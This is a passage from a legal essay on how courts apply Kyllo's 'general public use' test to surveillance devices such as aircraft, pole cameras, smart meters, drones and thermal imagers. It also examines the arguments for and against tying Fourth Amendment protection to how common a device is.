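The precedent Scalia cited is also weaker than he suggested. The officers in *Ciraolo* used only their eyes, so the Court did not consider a device that reveals what no eye could see from any position. It also did not consider the inside of a house. Slobogin calls the line of authority behind the general-public-use idea "thin indeed". Burger's remark about satellites in *Dow Chemical* did concern equipment, but it was dictum, and Scalia did not cite it in the footnote.

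### A firm line that could move

Reading the phrase as a requirement would also conflict with two of Scalia's stated aims. Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that the Fourth Amendment draws "a firm line at the entrance to the house", and he added that the line must also be bright, so that police and residents know which methods require a warrant. A line that depends on general public use is not firm, because it moves as more people buy the device, and it is not bright as long as nobody knows how many sales are enough.

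Scalia rejected the "intimate details" test partly because an officer could not know in advance whether a scan would be constitutional. The same objection applies to the public-use requirement. An officer is somewhat better placed under that requirement, since a police department could look up an imager's sales figures beforehand. But without a sales threshold for general public use, the officer still could not tell from those figures whether to get a warrant.

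Scalia said his rule would also preserve "that degree of privacy against government that existed" when the Amendment was adopted in 1791. An official then had to go inside a house, or ask someone who had been there, to learn how warm its rooms were. The number of thermal imagers in private hands today doesn't change that. If police could scan homes freely once imagers became common, residents would have less privacy from the government than they had in 1791.

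Scalia wrote that it would be "foolish" to claim that technology can never reduce privacy, and gave the example of aircraft, which have exposed gardens and uncovered parts of houses that were once private. The rule would not cover older tools such as lanterns and spyglasses even if it didn't mention general public use, because what an official could see through an open window with a spyglass could always be learned without physical intrusion. So a defender of the requirement could not justify it by extending Scalia's point to the founders, who had no protection from officials using the same tools as their neighbours. The phrase changes the result only for devices that reveal what an outsider could not have learned in 1791, and these are the devices that worried Scalia most. He described the government's research into radar and ultrasound that could detect people through walls, and wrote that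 the rule had to "take account of more sophisticated systems".

Seamon (2001), in *Kyllo v. United States and the Partial Ascendance of Justice Scalia's Fourth Amendment*, argues that the majority cannot have intended a ruling that would expire once thermal imagers became common, because that would defeat its stated purpose of taking the long view. He also thinks Scalia was trying to escape the "downward spiral" of the *Katz* test, in which each loss of privacy lowers the privacy people can reasonably expect. A public-use requirement would bring that spiral back into Scalia's rule.

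### A limit, a loophole or a concession?

Other scholars have read the phrase literally. Byrd (2003), in *Criminal Procedure*, treats it as a real limit and approves of it. On his account, *Kyllo* shifts the burden to the state, which can justify using a device on a home with a warrant, an exception to the warrant requirement, or proof that the device is in general public use. Byrd reasons that once a device is widely used, residents would know that their activities were open to public view. This does not follow for a device like a thermal imager. People may know that many others own one, and even own one themselves, but have no reason to think that a stranger is aiming one at their bedroom wall. Byrd also praises the rule as clear and predictable, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's failure to define general public use.

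Childers (2003), in *Kyllo v. United States*, reads the phrase in much the same way but calls the decision a "temporary reprieve" and its reasoning short-sighted, because he takes it to protect the home only from devices that are not yet widely used. If he is right about what the rule means, his criticism is hard to answer, and it has become more pressing as thermal cameras have become cheaper.

Slobogin calls *Kyllo*'s "general public use" qualification a "loophole" and thinks it could become a large one. He had reason to worry, because lower courts had already accepted similar arguments about homes. In 1988 the Supreme Court of South Dakota allowed police to photograph the inside of a residence with a zoom lens, partly because nobody had shown that the lens was "special equipment not generally in use". But Slobogin thinks a court could still find a search when police use a common device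 to look into a home. In a footnote he observes that *Kyllo* set aside considerations such as intimacy and the power of the device only in a case about uncommon technology, so a court could bring them back when the technology is common. He would prefer courts to treat a device's popularity as irrelevant.

The published opinions offer no evidence that Scalia added the reference to general public use to keep a fifth vote, since no member of the majority wrote separately. A bargain is possible, because his coalition was unusual and the words "at least where (as here)" look negotiated. But he could have written the same words on his own if he expected trouble with an old precedent and did not need to resolve it. Seamon comes closest to the idea of a bargain when he suggests that some Justices in the majority may have wanted to keep part of the *Katz* test because Scalia's historical method does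 not always protect privacy better. Souter and Ginsburg, for instance, had disagreed with Scalia in 1998 about whether a visitor can challenge a search of the host's home. But Seamon is explaining why the opinion mixes history with modern expectations, and he does not say that anyone asked for the reference to general public use.

The text best supports a more modest reading than any of these, close to Seamon's. Scalia inherited the idea from earlier cases, mentioned it because those cases seemed to require it, and put off deciding how much it mattered. "Loophole" is a fair name for the gap if it means a question the Court left unanswered rather than a permission it gave. "Real limit" fits the wording of the rule but not footnote 6, where Scalia could have defended the condition as a requirement and instead said only that it "may be a factor". A later court that allowed police to scan a home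 simply because the imager was common would therefore be extending *Kyllo*, while requiring a warrant for that scan would be consistent with the decision.

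## How do courts decide whether a technology is available to the public?

Before a court can decide whether a technology is available to the public, it must decide whether it is enough that a private person could have made the same observation as the police, or whether people must actually make such observations. The Supreme Court gave both answers before *Kyllo*, in cases where officers relied on their own eyes or hands. Lower courts have since applied its reasoning to cameras, electricity meters and drones.

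### Could people see it, or do they?

In *California v. Ciraolo* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1986), police in Santa Clara had an anonymous tip that marijuana was growing in a man's back garden. A 6-foot outer fence and a 10-foot inner fence hid the garden from the street, so an officer chartered a plane and flew over it with a colleague at 1,000 feet. Both officers were trained to recognise marijuana, and they identified plants 8 to 10 feet tall with the naked eye. Police then obtained a warrant and seized 73 plants.

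The State accepted that the garden was curtilage. Chief Justice Burger, writing for five Justices, still found no search, for two similar reasons. He wrote that any member of the public who flew there and glanced down "could have seen everything" the officers saw. He also wrote that flight had become "routine", which made it unreasonable to expect privacy from a naked-eye view at 1,000 feet. The first claim would be just as true if one plane a year crossed the garden, while the second depends on how much people fly. Burger thought both were true at 1,000 feet, so he did not have to choose between them.

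Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the real risk of being seen was "virtually nonexistent" because air travellers get only a fleeting glimpse of the ground and could hardly connect what they see with a particular person. He observed that many people build fences around their gardens but few build roofs over them. He also thought the Court would have required a warrant if Shutz had looked over the fence from a ladder.

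Powell had the stronger factual argument, but the public exposure principle has never required proof that anyone was looking. Someone who leaves the curtains open on a quiet street cannot complain when a passing police officer looks in. It is harder to say whether the sky over a garden is enough like a quiet street for the same rule to apply.

The U.S. Supreme Court divided over that question in *Florida v. Riley* (1989). A Pasco County officer was following up a tip about marijuana in a greenhouse behind Riley's mobile home. He could not see inside from the road, so he circled over the property twice in a helicopter at 400 feet. About a tenth of the greenhouse roof was missing, and through the gaps and the open sides he saw what he took to be marijuana.

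Justice White, writing for four Justices, asked mainly whether the flight was legal. Federal rules kept airplanes at least 500 feet up in such areas but let helicopters fly lower if they did so safely, so any member of the public could legally have flown a helicopter where the officer did. White added that the record contained no evidence that helicopters were rare at that height.

Justice O'Connor provided the fifth vote but rejected White's test because aviation rules exist to promote safety, not privacy. She asked whether members of the public travel at 400 feet "with sufficient regularity" to make an expectation of privacy unreasonable. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that relying on legality would, oddly, make Riley's privacy at 400 feet depend on whether the officer was in an airplane or a helicopter.

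All four dissenters agreed with O'Connor that actual public traffic mattered more than the legality of the flight. A majority of the Court therefore agreed with Riley on the legal test, but he lost because neither side had offered evidence about the traffic. O'Connor thought there was "reason to believe" that the public made considerable use of the air at 400 feet and above, and she required Riley to prove otherwise. Brennan thought private flights at that height were rare, except near airports and for traffic reports. He would have put the burden of proof on the State because it has better access to information about flight patterns. Justice Blackmun would have put the burden on prosecutors for every helicopter flight below 1,000 feet, and would have sent the case back to let them try to meet it.

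Brennan's point about access to information is stronger for devices. A defendant can watch for helicopters from the garden, but cannot easily find out how many people own a particular sensor or how they use it. O'Connor and Brennan did agree that frequent police flights do not show that the public flies at the same height. If police use counted as public use, police could make a technology "common" by buying a lot of it.

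In *Bond v. United States* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court paid closer attention to what people really do. A Border Patrol agent had checked the immigration status of passengers on a bus in Texas and, on his way out, squeezed the soft bags in the overhead racks. In Steven Bond's bag he felt a brick-like object, which turned out to be methamphetamine. Bond conceded that other passengers could have touched the bag. The government, citing *Ciraolo* and *Riley*, argued that he had exposed it to the public.

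In *Bond*, Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven Justices, held that squeezing a bus passenger's bag was a search. Passengers expect others to move their bags, but not to feel them "in an exploratory manner". Under the same reasoning Ciraolo might have won, since air passengers do not normally study other people's gardens. Rehnquist avoided that conclusion by writing that physical inspection is more intrusive than visual inspection. *Bond* therefore doesn't overrule the aerial cases, and police can argue that it doesn't apply to cameras.

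Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Scalia, argued in his *Bond* dissent that the agent had done nothing unusual. He cited newspaper accounts of passengers cramming luggage into overhead compartments and a flight attendant pounding a bag until it fitted. He also relied on Burger's point in *Ciraolo* about what any member of the public could have observed. Rehnquist cited no evidence about how passengers treat bags, and Breyer's newspaper stories mostly concerned airlines. The Justices disagreed about what the public does even though they had all presumably seen passengers handle luggage.

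### Six ways to measure access to a device

A court could measure public access to a device in at least six ways. These can give very different answers, as they do for the helicopter in *Riley*.

| Measure | What a court would ask | The helicopter in *Riley* |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale and use | May a private person own one and use it this way? | Yes. Federal rules allowed private flights at 400 feet. |
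| Price | Can an ordinary household afford one? | No. Brennan called it "very expensive". |
| Number owned | How many are in private hands? | The country had more than 10,000 registered helicopters, including government ones. |
| Rental | Can someone pay to use one, or hire an operator? | Yes, with enough money. |
| Skill | Can an untrained person operate it? | No. The country had an estimated 31,697 helicopter pilots. |
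| Similar private use | Do private people use it as the police did? | Rarely, according to Brennan. |

White cited the numbers of aircraft and pilots to show that helicopter flight was routine, while Brennan wrote that few ordinary citizens have access to a helicopter. Both were right, because helicopter flights can be routine even when few people have access to a helicopter.

The number of devices owned is a particularly poor guide to the Court's decisions. At the time of *Riley*, the United States had roughly one helicopter for every 25,000 people, and Justice Stevens's figures in *Kyllo* give about the same ratio for thermal imagers. Yet Justice Scalia joined Justice White's opinion in *Riley* calling helicopter flight routine, and twelve years later in *Kyllo* he was confident that thermal imaging was not routine. The two views can be reconciled if the test is what people know about the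 surveillance rather than how many devices exist, because people see and hear helicopters overhead but nobody notices an imager.

Lawful sale is the easiest measure for police to satisfy, since shops may sell nearly any device except a wiretap. Similar private use is the hardest to satisfy and the closest to the idea of public exposure, because residents have reason to expect a kind of observation only if other people make it.

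### Binoculars, zoom lenses and night vision

Courts have rarely needed to measure how available binoculars are to the public when officers used them. *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024), an Alaska Supreme Court case about a zoom lens, collects earlier rulings. In *On Lee v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that using field glasses or a telescope is not a forbidden search, even when the person being watched thinks he is in private. The Court made that remark under the old trespass rule, fifteen years before *Katz*, and did not base it on how many people own a telescope.

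Later state courts gave narrower approvals. In New Mexico, *State v. Rogers* (1983) allowed officers to use binoculars to verify marijuana they had already seen with the naked eye. In Wisconsin, *State v. Lange* (1990) allowed officers to view curtilage from the air through standard binoculars and "generally available" zoom lenses, provided that flights over the property were not rare and the aircraft was in lawful airspace. The Wisconsin court thus considered whether the lens was available to the public and, much as O'Connor did, whether the place from which officers used it was too.

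South Dakota's *State v. Vogel* (1988) let police photograph the inside of a residence with a zoom lens. The decision took its wording about equipment "not generally in use" from the 1976 Hawaii telescope case, which the government had lost. The finding on availability may not have changed the result in *Vogel*, since the court also stressed that Vogel had made no effort to hide his marijuana plants from the air or the ground.

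A California appeals court reached a similar result for night-vision goggles in *People v. Lieng* (2010). It distinguished the goggles from the thermal imager in *Kyllo* partly because the public could buy them, and partly because they amplify existing light and do not penetrate walls. The point about light is stronger because it explains why the goggles resemble a flashlight, and it would be equally true if only soldiers had them.

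### Eighteen months of pole cameras

In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied *Kyllo*'s phrase to cameras, a very common device. Agents investigating methamphetamine dealing in central Illinois had mounted three cameras on utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house, all on public property and without a warrant. The first went up in August 2014, and all three stayed until March 2016. They recorded day and night, and agents could zoom, pan and tilt them remotely, watch live and replay the stored footage. The agents counted more than 100 suspected drug deliveries.

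Judge Flaum, writing for the court, first considered the cameras apart from how long they had recorded. He held that cameras are now in general public use, because nearly every American carries one and many homes and businesses have them on their doors and walls. He also relied on the fact that Tuggle's driveway and the outside of his house were visible from the street.

Flaum's finding depends on how one describes the device. Although nearly everyone owns a camera, very few people keep a remotely controlled one on a pole, pointed at a neighbour's door, for a year and a half. Flaum answered that remote control and replay were "a far cry" from the highly sophisticated equipment mentioned in *Dow Chemical*. They are, but a device can be much less sophisticated than a satellite and still not be something the public uses.

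Flaum found further support in *Ciraolo*, where Shutz had photographed the garden with an ordinary 35-millimetre camera. Because the Supreme Court had not discussed the camera's effect, Flaum inferred that it considered the camera entirely permissible. A simpler explanation is that, as Burger wrote in a footnote, the parties had not raised the photograph as a separate issue and the warrant rested on what Shutz saw, not on the picture.

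The result in *Tuggle* would have been the same even if pole cameras had been rare, because Flaum also held that these cameras had revealed none of the hidden details of a home that *Kyllo* protects. A fence would probably have helped Tuggle more than evidence about camera sales. In *United States v. Cuevas-Sanchez* (1987), the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states held that using a pole camera to see over a 10-foot fence into a back garden was a search.

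Tuggle also argued that 18 months of recording was a search even if a moment of it was not. Flaum rejected this, partly because the cameras showed only what happened outside one house, not all of Tuggle's movements. *Telephone Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (2021), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, calls the reasoning an "odd two-step analysis", and the two steps are hard to reconcile. In the first, Flaum relied on what a "theoretical officer" could have seen without a camera. In the second, he refused to assume that the government could have posted agents on the poles for 18 months, calling the idea a fiction, though no passer-by would have stood there that long either.

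Flaum was uneasy about the law he was applying. He called the length of the surveillance "concerning, even if permissible", and warned of a "precarious circularity" in which each technology that spreads lowers expectations of privacy. He suggested it might soon be time to reconsider the *Katz* test.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Tuggle's case in February 2022. Khabbaz, in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes this as effectively upholding the decision, although a refusal to hear a case does not mean the Justices agreed with the result. In *United States v. House* (2024), the Seventh Circuit rejected another defendant's request to reconsider its rule on pole cameras.

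Other judges have disagreed about whether long recordings are searches. Flaum's survey includes a 2016 federal appeals decision that allowed ten weeks of pole-camera footage and a 2017 South Dakota decision that treated two months as a search. The disagreement is about how long police watched and what they could piece together, since a camera is equally common however long it records.

### Smart meters

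Three years before *Tuggle*, a different panel of the Seventh Circuit read *Kyllo*'s phrase much more strictly in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). A residents' group challenged electricity meters that a city-owned utility in Illinois had installed in people's homes without letting them opt out. The old meters typically gave the utility one figure a month, while the new ones recorded consumption every 15 minutes, and the utility kept the data for up to three years. Because a refrigerator, a television and a grow light draw power in different patterns, someone who analyses the readings can predict which appliances a home contains and when people use them.

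Judge Kanne, writing for the court, held that collecting the data was a search. He thought the readings were at least as revealing as the heat image in *Kyllo*, and might identify a grow light with more confidence. But he wrote that the exception for technology in general public use could allow even "an extremely invasive technology" to escape the warrant requirement. He took "general public use" to mean that the technology is both widely available and routinely used by the general public. Smart meters did not qualify, because only part of a specialised industry had adopted them.

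Kanne required routine use as well as availability, and he considered the particular kind of meter, while Flaum considered cameras in general. If Kanne had described the device as broadly as Flaum later did, he would have asked whether electricity meters are common, which they are, since nearly every home has one.

The availability finding affected the legal analysis more in *Naperville* than in any of the other cases here. On Kanne's reading, collecting the data would not have been a search if smart meters had been in general public use. The city still won because he held that the search was reasonable without a warrant. The utility's staff collected the data for purposes unrelated to law enforcement, the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order, and smart meters helped to reduce costs and restore power after failures. In practice, the finding only allowed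 Kanne to warn that collecting data at shorter intervals or giving police easier access might make the collection unreasonable. The Fourth Amendment would not have limited either change if there had been no search.

The law professor Orin Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes Is a 'Search'*, summarised the ruling as holding that the practice is a search at least until such meters come into general public use. That condition is uncomfortable when the government installs the meters, because Naperville's residents had no real choice about having one, and cities could weaken their residents' constitutional claim by installing more. In *Riley*, O'Connor and Brennan refused to let police flights establish public use, and it would make sense to exclude government-installed meters in a similar way.

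### A zoom lens in Alaska and a drone in Michigan

The Alaska Supreme Court declined to use commercial availability as a measure. In 2012 an informant told state troopers that John McKelvey was growing marijuana on his wooded property near Fairbanks. Trees hid the house and greenhouse from the ground, so two troopers flew past at about 600 feet, at least a quarter of a mile away, and took photographs through a lens that magnified the view roughly nine times. The photographs showed buckets of unidentifiable plants inside the translucent greenhouse. The troopers used the photographs to get a warrant, and found marijuana plants, methamphetamine, a loaded rifle and cash when they searched the property.

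The State argued in *McKelvey* that small planes are everywhere in Alaska and that anyone could buy the camera and lens. Justice Borghesan, writing for the court, accepted that Alaskans fly a great deal. But he found no support for the idea that they regularly examine people's yards through high-powered lenses, since they point their cameras at scenery and wildlife. He in effect asked whether private people use the equipment the way the troopers had.

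Borghesan more completely rejected the argument about buying the camera. He wrote that commercial availability is "not an appropriate measure" of whether government surveillance violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. Powell had raised the same objection in *Dow Chemical*, as had Stevens in *Kyllo*, and Borghesan quoted Flaum's warning about circularity. He also gave little weight to online satellite pictures of the property, which show a single moment and are not updated often.

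He was interpreting the Alaska Constitution, which expressly protects privacy and, in his view, requires judges to ask what is consistent with a free society. He did not decide whether the flight also violated the Fourth Amendment, and the state's court of appeals had thought a federal violation "unlikely". The troopers would have had a good case under the federal decisions, so rejecting the State's measure probably changed the result.

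The ruling covers only the use of lenses or binoculars from an aircraft to view curtilage hidden from the ground. In Alaska, police on the ground may still use binoculars or a flashlight to look at what is in open view. Two of the five justices would have required a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a lens.

Even Borghesan blurred two of the measures when he described federal law. He wrote that *Kyllo* depended largely on whether police had used a "commercially available device", although the public could already rent thermal imagers. Treating commercial availability as the test is an easy mistake that favours the police.

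A Michigan zoning dispute raised the same issue about a drone. The Michigan State Police's *MSP Legal Update No. 149* explains that Long Lake Township had settled an earlier case against Todd and Heather Maxon. The township later used a drone, without their consent, to photograph parts of their property not visible from the ground, and sued them again. In March 2021 the Michigan Court of Appeals held, 2–1, that the Maxons had a reasonable expectation of privacy against drone surveillance. According to *Search & Seizure*, by the law firm Komorn Law, the majority considered drones "qualitatively different" from airplanes and helicopters. Judge Fort Hood dissented, partly because the drone was commercially available and had recorded only what was plainly visible from public airspace, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage.

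Fort Hood's reasoning resembles White's in *Riley*, since it depends on what anyone may lawfully buy and where anyone may lawfully fly. The majority found a search even though the drone met both conditions. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, reports that the Court of Appeals later allowed the township to use the photographs. In *Long Lake Tp. v. Maxon* (2024), the Michigan Supreme Court settled the evidence dispute in the township's favour because suppression was not available in this kind of civil case. The court did not decide whether flying the drone was a search, or whether it mattered that anyone could buy one.

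## Should constitutional protection depend on how common a device is?

Powell, Stevens and Borghesan all objected to a rule under which people lose privacy because a device sells well. Many judges have relied on availability anyway. One serious argument for doing so is that people can protect themselves only against devices they know about.

### Knowing what to guard against

One argument for considering how common a device is holds that courts may fairly treat a failure to guard against a common device as a choice to be seen. People who live opposite an apartment block know that others own binoculars, so they can close their curtains, but they can do little about a device that only the police have and nobody else has heard of. Orin Kerr offered a version of this argument in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant* (2010), as one possible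 reason for Scalia's phrase "general public use". Once the public widely uses a technology, it may no longer be reasonable to expect that nobody will use it. Kerr calls this the probabilistic model of the Fourth Amendment.

The federal appeals court that ruled against Danny Kyllo had also held that he showed no expectation of privacy because he had not tried to conceal the heat escaping from his home, according to the case summary in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*.

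But people can own a device without using it to watch their neighbours. Many households have a ladder, yet people don't expect a stranger to climb one outside their bedroom window. Slobogin points out that people buy binoculars for birdwatching and sports, telescopes for stargazing and night-vision equipment for hunting. He also doubts that a person whom police secretly watch through such a device has "knowingly" exposed anything, as *Katz* requires.

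Precautions also cost money. Curtains are cheap, but hiding a room's warmth takes insulation, and householders would have to keep up with new devices as they went on sale. In 2002 Slobogin found a telescope at Wal-Mart for $59.87 and a night-vision monocular for $129.87, while an online seller offered binoculars that worked in the dark up to 50 feet for $11.95. An officer could use a single device on a whole town, where every household would have to pay for its own shielding, including the great majority with no crime to hide.

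People may also own a device without knowing what it reveals. Kozinski and Nguyen (2012), a federal appeals judge and his former law clerk, use the mobile phone as an example in *Has Technology Killed the Fourth Amendment*. Almost 90 percent of Americans used one, but most did not realise they were carrying a tracking device. Between September 2008 and October 2009, the carrier Sprint Nextel located its customers' phones for law enforcement more than eight million times. If the availability test is fair because people have notice, a court should ask what they know about a device's capabilities, which sales figures do not measure.

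### Should police see less than a neighbour?

A second argument for the test is that police should not have to ignore what any neighbour could see with ordinary equipment. The lawyer Scott Greenfield, replying to Kerr on his own blog, Simple Justice, proposed that using any device to learn something otherwise unobtainable should count as a search. Kerr answered in the comments with examples of an officer on a public street who sees evidence through an open window because sunglasses cut the glare, because eyeglasses correct his poor sight, or because he shines a flashlight. Greenfield excused the sunglasses and eyeglasses, since people do not wear them to search, but would have required a warrant for the flashlight.

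Few judges would go that far, and the availability test gives the expected answer in all of Kerr's cases. Kerr suggests in his post that Scalia may have added the public-use condition to reconcile *Kyllo* with the decisions since the 1920s that let police use lights. But those decisions, like *Lee*, can also be explained by what the light revealed rather than by how many people owned one.

A reader of Greenfield's blog raised the more practical worry that police would fall behind criminals who already have better tools. Greenfield replied that with a warrant, police can use whatever a magistrate allows. He could have added that a drug grower has little use for a device that looks into other people's houses.

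The comparison with a neighbour also leaves out what the observer can do afterwards. A neighbour who notices a hot garage roof can gossip about it or call the police, but an officer can get a warrant, search the house and arrest the owner, and a prosecutor can then seek a prison sentence.

Neighbours are not always free to look. Slobogin counted at least 25 states with laws against looking into homes. Most of these laws require a trespass, and several apply only to people with a sexual motive, so much snooping remains legal. But California makes it a crime to use binoculars, a telescope or a camera to view certain private interiors with intent to invade someone's privacy, even if the viewer is outside the property. If police may do only what a law-abiding neighbour may do, an officer in California could not rely on binoculars being common. Virginia's law, by contrast, exempts officers conducting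 a lawful criminal investigation.

### Social practice and political pressure

Defenders of the test can also argue that expectations follow social practice, and that a court applying *Katz* must use the expectations people actually have. Kozinski and Nguyen, who want stronger protection for privacy, accept some of this. They guess that if Katz stood on a street corner today shouting into a mobile phone, the Supreme Court would find no reasonable expectation of privacy.

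The practice is hard to determine. Kozinski and Nguyen imagine 100 people, of whom 90 guard their privacy and 10 are exhibitionists. Because only the exhibitionists are visible, a judge who looks around for prevailing attitudes will probably underestimate how much people value privacy.

*Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (2020), a law review article, notes that the Supreme Court has ruled both that the likelihood of detection affects the Amendment's scope and that it does not. Vitiello objects that the decisions since *Katz* let technology companies define that scope, which he calls "flagrantly inappropriate". This slightly overstates the companies' role, since customers also decide which products succeed, but a customer who buys an infrared thermometer to find draughts is not expressing a view about police powers.

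The best political argument for the test is that courts could concentrate on rare devices and leave common ones to legislators. If only the police own a device, most people will never encounter it and have little reason to ask for a law restricting it. Once the device is in the shops, anyone may become its target, including legislators and their families, and people will press for a law. The laws against peeping show that legislators do respond. Companies can also respond to public pressure. Kozinski and Nguyen describe how Facebook began telling users' friends in 2007 what they had bought on other websites, then dropped the feature after tens of thousands of people protested and some sued.

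People protested in that case because they could see what was happening to them, but they rarely notice when an officer points a sensor at their wall. A legislature can also restrict private use of a device and exempt the police, as Virginia did, so public anger about prying neighbours may not limit police surveillance.

### The price of a thermal camera

Thermal cameras show how the test works over time. Slobogin and Kerr recorded the prices of infrared devices in the decade after *Kyllo*.

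| Date | Device | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cheap thermal imager | Over $12,000 | Slobogin |
| 2002 | Higher-resolution imager | $28,000 to $50,000 | Slobogin |
| 2002 | High-end imager for helicopters | Over $100,000 | Slobogin |
| About 2007 | Infrared thermometer that reads one spot | About $120 | The Volokh Conspiracy |
| January 2010 | Infrared thermometer that reads one spot | $50 | The Volokh Conspiracy |
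| January 2010 | Handheld camera with a full thermal image | $1,995 | The Volokh Conspiracy |

The cheapest full thermal imager cost about a sixth as much in 2010 as in 2002. Prices kept falling, and since 2014 thermal cameras that plug into a phone have sold for a few hundred dollars.

Kerr asked in January 2010 whether *Kyllo*'s result was still good law. He had scanned the outside walls of his own house in winter with his $120 thermometer. The parts next to the radiators were 5 to 10 degrees warmer, so he could work out roughly where the radiators were. The agents had obtained the same kind of information about Kyllo's garage. Kerr then imagined an officer buying the $50 model on Amazon and pointing it at a house to look for grow lamps. That would have been a search in 2001, but he was not sure that it still was, and he concluded that there was "a decent case" that police no longer needed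 a warrant.

He also noticed that the answer might depend on what counts as the device. Single-spot thermometers were much more common than thermal cameras, but a patient officer could get much the same information from either. A court that treated them as separate devices might require a warrant for the camera but not for the thermometer, while a court that grouped them together might allow both without a warrant because of the thermometer's popularity.

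Kerr's informal evidence of public use consisted of advertisements, online prices and 43 favourable customer reviews of one thermometer. The production figures in the *Kyllo* trial record were better evidence of sales. The advertisements do show that buyers were meant to use the product to take a baby's temperature, check a car engine or find where a house needed insulation. If "general public use" means that people readily buy infrared devices, Kerr's case was already good in 2010 and is better now. But the phrase could also mean that people commonly point them at other people's homes, and nothing in his post suggests that they did.

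Police do not seem to have treated *Kyllo* as a temporary rule in its first few years, though the evidence is thin. CYB3RCRIM3 (2008), a law blog, found slight anecdotal evidence that officers were getting warrants for thermal imagers even when the target was not a home. Greenfield thought the problem was that Scalia had framed the rule with "built in obsolescence".

### The erosion argument

Powell, Stevens and Greenfield were all making a version of what can be called the erosion argument. Set out in full, it has four premises:

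1. Police may use any device in general public use on a home without a warrant.
2. Devices that reveal what happens inside homes become cheaper and more common.
3. A common device reveals at least as much as it did when it was rare.
4. People buy these devices for purposes of their own, and nobody decides that police should gain new powers as a result.

It follows that residents will lose protection against the same intrusion without anyone having chosen to reduce it.

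Premise 1 overstates current law, because *Kyllo* left open whether police use of a common device is a search. The argument is better understood as a reason not to adopt premise 1. Treating general public use as one factor among several would only soften the result, since that factor would still favour the police more each time prices fell.

Thermal cameras support premise 2, and so do older inventions. Slobogin reports that the flashlight dates from 1898 and that its makers were advertising it heavily a year later. But legislators can interrupt a device's spread, as they have with wiretapping equipment. Premise 2 also matters less if courts consider only private uses similar to the police's, because thermal cameras that owners point at their own walls would not count, however many there were. A defender of the test could avoid the erosion argument this way, but then even binoculars might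 not qualify as publicly available, and the test would no longer explain the cases it was supposed to explain.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute for any single device, and later models usually reveal more. Kozinski and Nguyen do give some reason to think that technology also adds privacy. Shops once kept carbon copies of credit card details that a dishonest employee could take from the bin, and in 1989 someone listened in on a private call between Prince Charles and Camilla Parker Bowles. Encryption has made both much harder. People can also order embarrassing products online without facing a cashier. But these gains mostly protect people from strangers and shop assistants. Online sellers keep records that the government can ask for, and neither encryption nor online shopping stops the police from scanning a house.

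Against premise 4, a defender could say that legislators who watch a device spread and do nothing have in effect made a choice. That might be fair if legislators knew how police were using the device, but Kozinski and Nguyen describe a "vicious cycle" in which they usually wouldn't know. A company sells a popular product, and the government starts using the same technology or asks for the data. Most people learn of this only when prosecutors use the results in court, where the defendant is then told that the technology is in general public use.

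The erosion argument therefore succeeds against any version of the test based on price, ownership or rental. The argument does not depend on any change in what people want or expect. If sales alone removed protection, a resident would lose it even if every buyer of a thermal camera still thought police should get a warrant.

### Waiting for a market

The test can also be too strict with the police. Suppose a sensor could detect only vapour from explosives and revealed nothing else about a house. Few private people would want one, so it would never come into general public use, and police would need a warrant to point it at a home. If thermal cameras became common, police could scan a home for warm rooms without a warrant, and perhaps notice someone taking a bath. Police who wanted to avoid applying for a warrant would therefore have a reason to choose the more revealing device.

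A defender could answer that waiting is useful. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), which Kozinski and Nguyen quote, Justice Kennedy warned that judges risk error if they say too much about a new technology "before its role in society has become clear". While a device is rare, police can use it with a warrant and the public can learn what it does. This is a sensible reason for caution about new devices, but it does not explain why the caution should end when sales rise rather than when people understand the risks.

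The government may also be able to make a device common sooner. When the California appeals court allowed night-vision goggles in *People v. Lieng*, it first cited their common use by the military, police and border patrol, then their sale on the internet and in sporting goods stores. The privacy blogger Dissent (2010) reproduces the passage in *Use of night vision goggles not a Fourth Amendment search*. The blog Windypundit (2010) called the court's explanation "entertainingly bizarre". Counting official use is a mistake, and O'Connor and Brennan had already declined to count police flights in *Florida v. Riley*.

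A court can leave government-owned devices out of the count, but correcting for the indirect effect of government demand on prices and products is much harder. Slobogin reports that the US Army alone had bought more than 100,000 pairs of binoculars by the First World War. He also quotes an industry report from 2000 which said that night-vision devices, once reserved for the military and police, had fallen sharply in price and were reaching civilians. Large government orders can help a manufacturer pay for development and lower its costs, and ordinary people may then buy the cheaper product. A court could not easily work out how many of those private sales would have happened without the government's orders.

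Legislators could also stop a device from ever coming into general public use. Slobogin proposes that Congress make it a crime for civilians to spy on homes with technology. Such spying could then never lawfully be in general use, so the exception for common devices would no longer matter for homes. The proposal would work, but it shows how strange the test is, because whether police need a warrant would depend on whether the law bans civilians from spying.

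### What surveys have found

People might come to expect less privacy as devices spread. If so, the test would have a factual basis that sales figures alone do not provide. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 case on dialled telephone numbers, the Supreme Court said that subjective expectations "cannot be scientifically gauged" and then, as Vitiello recounts, declared what telephone users must believe. Researchers have since tried to measure such expectations.

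In an early study, *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) asked 217 people to rate the intrusiveness of 50 police methods taken from court decisions. They ranked the methods by average rating, from looking through foliage in a public park (1st, the least intrusive) to a body cavity search (50th, the most intrusive). Slobogin's later article gives the ranks of three methods that involved equipment: shining a flashlight down an alley beside a home (3rd), flying a helicopter 400 yards above a back garden (10th), and watching someone in a front garden through binoculars (33rd). The use of binoculars ranked between searching a car's trunk (29th) and searching a garage (37th), both of which require probable cause.

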